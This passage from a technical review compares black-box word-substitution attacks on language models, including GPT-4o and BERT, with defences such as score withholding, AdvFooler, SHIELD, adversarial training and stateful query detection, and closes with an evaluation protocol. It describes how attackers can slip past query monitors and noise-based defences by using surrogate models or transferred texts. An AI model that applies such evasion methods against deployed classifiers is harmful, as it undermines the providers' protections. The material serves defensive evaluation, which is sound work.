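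Asking the model for its confidence as a single number between 0 and 1 worked less well than asking for many rated guesses. The attack success rate was 16.7% instead of 19.7% on SST-2, and 25.9% instead of 45.7% on StrategyQA. Formento and colleagues suggest that a single number gives coarser feedback. An attacker could also estimate the model's confidence by asking the same question 20 times and counting the answers, but this would take 20 times as many queries.

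#### Results on GPT-4o

Formento and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, with about 100 texts per dataset. The stronger version in the last column ranks words by deletion, tries up to 50 synonyms per word instead of 20, and changes up to 10 words per text on SST-2 and 20 on AG News.

| Dataset | SSPAttack | Stated confidence, random order | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
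| SST-2 | 5.3% (61) | 14.6% (42) | 28.4% (108) |
| AG News | 1.1% (144) | 9.2% (82) | 14.8% (412) |
| StrategyQA | 20.0% (19) | 29.7% (21) | 36.8% (40) |

GPT-4o was harder to fool than the small open models, especially on news topics. The stronger version of the attack raised the attack success rate on all three datasets. But it changed the order in which words were replaced, the number of synonyms and, on two datasets, the number of words, all at the same time, so the results don't show how much the ranking contributed. On AG News, the stronger version took five times as many queries for about five more successes.

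The method also requires an attacker who can write the prompt. If an application inserts a customer's review into fixed instructions and returns only a label, the attacker can't ask for a confidence score. An attacker who knows which model the application uses could query that model through its API instead. But the model would be another stand-in for the application, and its scores could differ because it would be given different instructions.

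### Choosing by access and budget

An attacker who can see the target's scores but has fewer queries than the text has words can't finish a deletion ranking. They need either a word order that takes no target queries or finished texts from a surrogate. In the SEP-Attack tests, such texts did better with 10 queries than direct searches did with 100. With several times as many queries as words, a deletion ranking on the target is a sound choice for short texts, and a surrogate ranking is more attractive for long ones. With thousands of queries, the evidence favours beam search, at least on short texts.

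The choice is harder with label-only access. Asking a chat model for its confidence, when possible, currently looks like the best way to search it directly. Otherwise, LimeAttack does slightly better than its rivals at 100 queries, and SEP-Attack's results suggest trying finished texts from several surrogates first. A surrogate ranking seems well suited here because it avoids the ranking queries, but no experiment described here isolates its effect on a target that returns only labels. For an attack on hundreds of similar texts, learning from past queries may work better than either a surrogate ranking or direct search, though that method's replacement step would need another source of guidance if the target doesn't return scores.

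Starting with a surrogate and then querying the target might combine these advantages. Explain2Attack does this by taking its word order from a surrogate before querying the target. Hossam and colleagues compared it with an attack that gets the ranking from the target, but not with one that finishes its texts on the surrogate. SEP-Attack's tests compared texts finished on the surrogate with direct search, but didn't continue working on failed texts by querying the target. None of these studies compares the combined attack with both surrogate-only attacks and direct search under the same budget and replacement rules.

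It may be worth testing a combination of the two rankings, in which the surrogate shortlists m words, as a small model does in AttriBoT, and the attacker ranks only those words on the target. This attack takes m + tk queries. In the 60-word example, a shortlist of 15 would take 15 + 20 = 35 queries, compared with 40 for the surrogate ranking alone and 80 for the target ranking alone. The gain over the surrogate ranking grows if the surrogate ranks the vulnerable word lower. If it ranked the word twelfth, the surrogate ranking alone would take 120 queries and the shortlist would still take 35. The shortlist would miss the word if the surrogate ranked it below fifteenth.

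With label-only access, the surrogate could instead supply the starting text. TextHoaxer and SSPAttack begin by replacing words until the target's label changes, and they can't continue if that fails. A text that several surrogates misclassify might be a better start, and the attacker could then use target queries to restore as many of the original words as possible.

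## What protects a model, and how should it be tested?

Hiding scores, adding randomness and monitoring queries make it harder for an attacker to learn from the target's answers. These defences protect less when the attacker gets the word ranking from a surrogate model, and least when the surrogate supplies the whole altered text. Adversarial training changes how the target responds to altered words, so it can help wherever the ranking came from.

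| Defence | Effect on ranking by query | Effect on replacements | Effect on queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding scores | Most words tie at zero | Hides partial progress | Attacker needs more |
| Randomness in the model | Scrambles the order | Blurs the comparison of synonyms | Attacker needs repeats |
| Adversarial training | No direct effect | Fewer replacements change the label | Attacker usually needs more |
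| Query monitoring | Can flag the shortened texts | Can flag runs of similar versions | Limits how many go unnoticed |

### Withholding scores

Returning only labels makes it harder for an attacker to rank words by deleting them and to choose replacements. Ranking the words with an open model avoids only the first problem, while transferring finished adversarial texts from an open model avoids both.

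*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a milder option, which is to truncate the probabilities or add noise to them. Truncation may still reveal the most important word, which is the one the attacker mostly needs. Suppose a target is 83% confident in a label, and deleting each of three words separately lowers that to 81%, 79% and 58%. If the target rounds to the nearest 10%, the first two words tie, but the third still stands out.

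Neither option changes the model's predictions, so accuracy stays the same. But both disadvantage honest users who need the confidence scores, for example to send uncertain cases to a person.

### Adding noise inside the model

Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, propose AdvFooler, which adds fresh random noise to the model's internal state at every layer each time it runs:

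z_l+1 = h_l(z_l + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, νI)

Here h_l is layer l, z_l is its input and ν sets the amount of noise. For small noise in a single layer, the deletion score of word w becomes its true value plus a random error with variance

ν × (‖g(X)‖² + ‖g(X∖w)‖²)

where g is the gradient of the label's score with respect to the internal state. (The printed theorem omits the squares.) In one news text, the noise moved "Yesterday" to the top of the ranking in place of "Airlines".

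When an attacker queries the original text once, the noise in that reading shifts every word's score equally, so only noise on the shortened texts can change the ranking. If two words' true scores differ by 0.05 and each reading has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the attacker puts them in the wrong order 24% of the time. Averaging ten readings of each shortened text reduces that to about 1%, but takes ten times as many queries. A surrogate ranking has no such noise and takes no queries to the closed model.

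On AG News, AdvFooler lowered TextFooler's attack success rate (ASR) against BERT from 60.9% to 45.9% and raised its average number of queries from 317 to 701. On IMDB, the ASR fell from 87.2% to 47.3%. Ranking takes the same number of queries with or without AdvFooler's noise, so the extra queries come from the replacement stage. Hoang and colleagues attribute them to the attacker starting with the wrong words, but noise also makes synonyms harder to compare, and they don't separate the two effects. Ranking the words with a surrogate model would remove only the effect of starting with the wrong words.

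They also tested an attacker who repeats queries to average out the noise. With the usual query budget, AdvFooler's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 50.1% to 70.2% because the attack ran out of queries. With ten times the budget, accuracy fell to 41.0%, close to the 36.8% of BERT without noise.

Their paper lists transfer from surrogates among the topics it does not cover, but an appendix reports a similar test. The researchers ran HotFlip, the gradient-based attack, on either the noisy model or the same weights without noise, and then gave the resulting texts to the noisy model.

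| How HotFlip built the texts, and the target | ASR, AG News | ASR, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| On plain BERT, against plain BERT | 60.0% | 35.8% |
| Through the noise, against AdvFooler | 34.2% | 8.2% |
| On the noise-free weights, against AdvFooler | 48.5% | 16.6% |

The noise still helped the defender when the attacker ignored it, but on AG News it was less than half as effective. This attack is close to a worst case for the defender, since no ordinary surrogate has the target's own weights.

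The RanMASK defence trains a model on heavily masked texts and classifies each input by a vote over many masked copies. It did much better in the same test, with ASRs of 3.9% and 9.8%. If an attacker runs RanMASK's weights on unmasked text, the results may be a poor guide to how the defence behaves, which would make the test too easy. RanMASK was less accurate than AdvFooler on ordinary AG News texts (90.1% against 93.7%) and took longer to classify the IMDB test set (1,752 seconds against 77).

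Hoang and colleagues chose the amount of noise so that accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. On IMDB, it fell from 92.1% to 91.9%. On AG News, it fell by either 1.5 or 0.5 points, because the table lists plain BERT's accuracy as 95.1% but its column of differences implies 94.2%.

### Changing the output layer at random

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, leave most of the model alone and replace its last layer with five small classifiers, called heads. The output is a weighted average:

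ŷ = (1/5) × Σ_j α_j w_j ỹ_j, with α = softmax((w + noise) / τ)

Here ỹ_j is the output of head j, w_j is a learned weight that depends on the input, and τ controls how strongly the average favours one head. Training pushes the heads to rely on different words. Deleting or replacing a word can therefore change which head dominates, so that the attacker is comparing scores from effectively different models. This disrupts both the ranking and the choice of synonyms.

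Le and colleagues tested 14 attacks on three tasks. BERT's average accuracy under attack rose from 27% to 36% on film reviews, from 41% to 51% on hate speech and from 65% to 88% on clickbait. Its average F1 score on unaltered texts, a measure similar to accuracy, stayed at 0.91. The researchers chose τ by its performance against TextFooler and DeepWordBug on validation data, so the results for those two attacks may be somewhat inflated.

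SHIELD targets direct attacks, and Le and colleagues state that they did not design it to stop transferred attacks. All five heads take the same internal representation as input from the unchanged part of the model. If a finished text moves that representation far enough towards another label, changing the weights on the heads may not restore the original prediction.

### Training on altered texts

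Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data with their original labels. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) made this faster with an attack called A2T, which ranks words by the gradient of the training loss and replaces them with near-synonyms. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. TextFooler's time fell to 8,760 seconds when the only change was to rank words by gradient instead of by deletion.

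They trained BERT for one round on ordinary texts, then three more rounds with altered versions added, equal in number to 20% of the training set. The next table compares this model with BERT trained in the ordinary way.

| Dataset | ASR of A2T, before and after | ASR of TextFooler, before and after | Accuracy on original texts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9%, 12.7% | 85.0%, 66.0% | 94.0%, 94.5% |
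| MR | 20.9%, 13.2% | 91.6%, 90.6% | 85.4%, 85.6% |
| Yelp | 25.4%, 11.5% | 55.9%, 57.9% | 96.3%, 96.7% |
| SNLI | 53.3%, 15.6% | 97.5%, 92.2% | 90.3%, 90.2% |

The training barely reduced accuracy and worked well against A2T, the attack used in training. It helped substantially against TextFooler only on IMDB. A defender who tested only against A2T would greatly overestimate the protection.

A2T uses gradient ranking to produce training examples quickly. The defence isn't limited to attackers who use gradients or rank words on the target. Training might also change which words the model relies on and so make a surrogate's ranking less accurate, but Yoo and Qi did not test this.

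They did give the trained model texts that had fooled ordinary BERT. It correctly classified 94.0% of TextFooler's altered IMDB reviews, but only 57.6% of those from MR. The high IMDB figure may not mean that the training protects against transfer, because in the tests by Jin and colleagues, ordinary BERT also resisted nearly all the IMDB texts built on other classifiers. To show what the training added, the researchers would need to give the same texts to a second ordinary BERT with different starting weights.

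### Finished texts against defended classifiers

Liu and colleagues ran SEP-Attack on two defended versions of BERT, one with SHIELD and one trained on examples from HotFlip. The last column below multiplies accuracy on the original texts by the share that survived SEP-Attack, so it reflects both how the defence affects accuracy on those texts and how well it resists the attack.

| Target | Accuracy, original texts | ASR, SEP-Attack, 10 texts | ASR, best direct attack, 100 queries | Accuracy left after SEP-Attack |
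|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, plain BERT | 93.0% | 58.8% | 40.5% | 38% |
| AG News, SHIELD | 88.0% | 47.1% | 41.6% | 47% |
| AG News, HotFlip training | 91.6% | 33.3% | 30.0% | 61% |
| IMDB, plain BERT | 90.9% | 99.1% | 45.4% | 1% |
| IMDB, SHIELD | 88.0% | 97.9% | 37.8% | 2% |
| IMDB, HotFlip training | 89.6% | 85.4% | 45.2% | 13% |

HotFlip training protected better than SHIELD on both datasets and reduced accuracy less. This fits the idea that a defence against transfer has to change how the model responds to the replacements. But even HotFlip training left BERT with only 13% accuracy under attack on IMDB, where a 15% limit allows SEP-Attack to change about 32 words in an average review.

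With 500 texts per dataset, the 95% interval for SEP-Attack's 47.1% against SHIELD is about 42% to 52%. On the two defended AG News models, its leads over the best direct attack could be due to chance, but its leads on IMDB are far too large for that.

SHIELD also gave little protection against the direct attacks on AG News. TextFooler's ASR was 18.8% on plain BERT and 19.8% with SHIELD, while the ASR of HQA-Attack, which uses only labels, rose from 33.0% to 41.6%. The lower accuracy of this version of SHIELD may be one of several causes of the HQA-Attack increase. Some successes may also be random changes in the model's answer, since the paper does not describe retesting the texts that seemed to work.

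### Watching for similar queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) observes that attackers who probe a model send long runs of nearly identical queries. A provider can store past queries and look for such runs. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a detector that keeps a user's last k queries and raises an alarm if the next one is, on average, too close to them. After an alarm, it clears the stored queries and starts again.

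This rule can raise at most one alarm every k + 1 queries. Suppose k is 50 and all of a user's queries are part of an attack on one 215-word review. Ranking the words by deletion takes 216 queries and could set off four alarms before the attacker tries a replacement. If the attacker instead gets the ranking from a surrogate and sends only 40 replacement queries, or sends only ten finished texts, the detector never receives enough queries to start checking. A smaller k would catch shorter attacks but would probably also flag more honest users, such as people revising a draft.

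Lee and colleagues try to reduce such false alarms with a detector that, after finding similar queries, also tests whether the model's scores depend on one another over time. An attacker who searches the model uses earlier answers to choose each query, while frames from a security camera look alike but don't depend on what the model returned. In their best results, the detector caught every attack sequence with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier system. The experiments use only images and exclude transfer attacks.

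A 6% false-positive rate is high for a busy service. If one sequence in 1,000 contained an attack, there would be about 60 false alarms for every real attack. The second check also seems badly suited to finished texts, because the attacker writes all of them before seeing any answer. The attacker can also write a deletion ranking's queries in advance, although the replacement queries that follow depend on earlier answers.

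A defender can instead examine each text on its own, regardless of how many queries came before. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) ranks the words of an incoming text by importance and tests how stable the text's embedding is when those words change. If the defender has no access to the model's gradients, the method can take the ranking from a surrogate model.

### A test protocol

To evaluate a defence, an evaluator can run the order-only test described earlier on the model with and without the defence.

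1. Choose at least several hundred texts that both versions classify correctly. Also report each version's accuracy on all the original texts, so that the defence's cost is visible.
2. Run the attack in several random orders, in the orders from several surrogates and in the target's own order, with the same replacement rules and budget throughout.
3. Separately, send finished texts built on the surrogates, along with control texts that use random permitted synonyms. Report the ASR for one text and for ten.
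4. Repeat each apparent success if the target is random, and have people check that the label still holds.

The query limit has to be low enough that the order in which an attack tries words affects the result. Hoang and colleagues allowed 50 queries per token, or more than 2,000 for a typical AG News text, while TextFooler used an average of 317 against plain BERT. An evaluator could report results at 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, both with and without counting the queries used for ranking.

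Several surrogates are necessary because their agreement with a target varies widely, as the BoolQ tests showed. The evaluator should report every surrogate's result. If they present the best surrogate's result as what an attacker could achieve, they should choose that surrogate using a separate set of texts.

Comparing attacks that use the target's word ranking with attacks that use a surrogate's shows which stage a defence affects. Suppose a defence lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 60% to 40% with the target's ranking, but only from 55% to 50% with the surrogate's. Most of its benefit then depends on the attacker querying the target to rank words. If the ASR falls by 20 points with both rankings, the defence probably acts on the word replacements.

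A target whose answers vary between runs needs a stricter definition of a successful attack than a single error. If it misclassifies a text 30% of the time, an attacker who sends that text ten times has a 97% chance of seeing at least one error. Hoang and colleagues reran each supposed success from a label-only attack five times and used the most common answer. Under that rule, the text above would count as a success only 16% of the time if there were two labels.

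#### Checking that the label survives

Yoo and Qi warn that replacements from a masked language model often fit the sentence but change its meaning. They suspect this is why RoBERTa looked more vulnerable than BERT to one such attack, since a better model is more likely to change its answer correctly when the meaning changes. Without human checks, an evaluation can therefore score the better model as less robust.

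The evaluator should have several people label each text in a mix of originals and altered versions, without telling them which is which. Their labels for the originals show how often people disagree with the dataset even when the text is unaltered. Suppose an attack succeeds on 240 of 400 texts, and people confirm the original label for 85 of a random sample of 100 successes. The corrected attack success rate is 0.60 × 0.85, or 51%. Allowing for sampling error in both proportions, the 95% interval is about 45% to 57%.

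#### Intervals on every rate

The evaluator can use a bootstrap for differences between orders, as Chlenski and colleagues did for their agreement scores. They resampled whole prompts with replacement 1,000 times and recalculated the result each time. The evaluator would resample whole texts, keeping each text's results under all the orders together, and use the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Five random orders of the same review are five measurements of one text, so treating them as five texts would make the interval too narrow.
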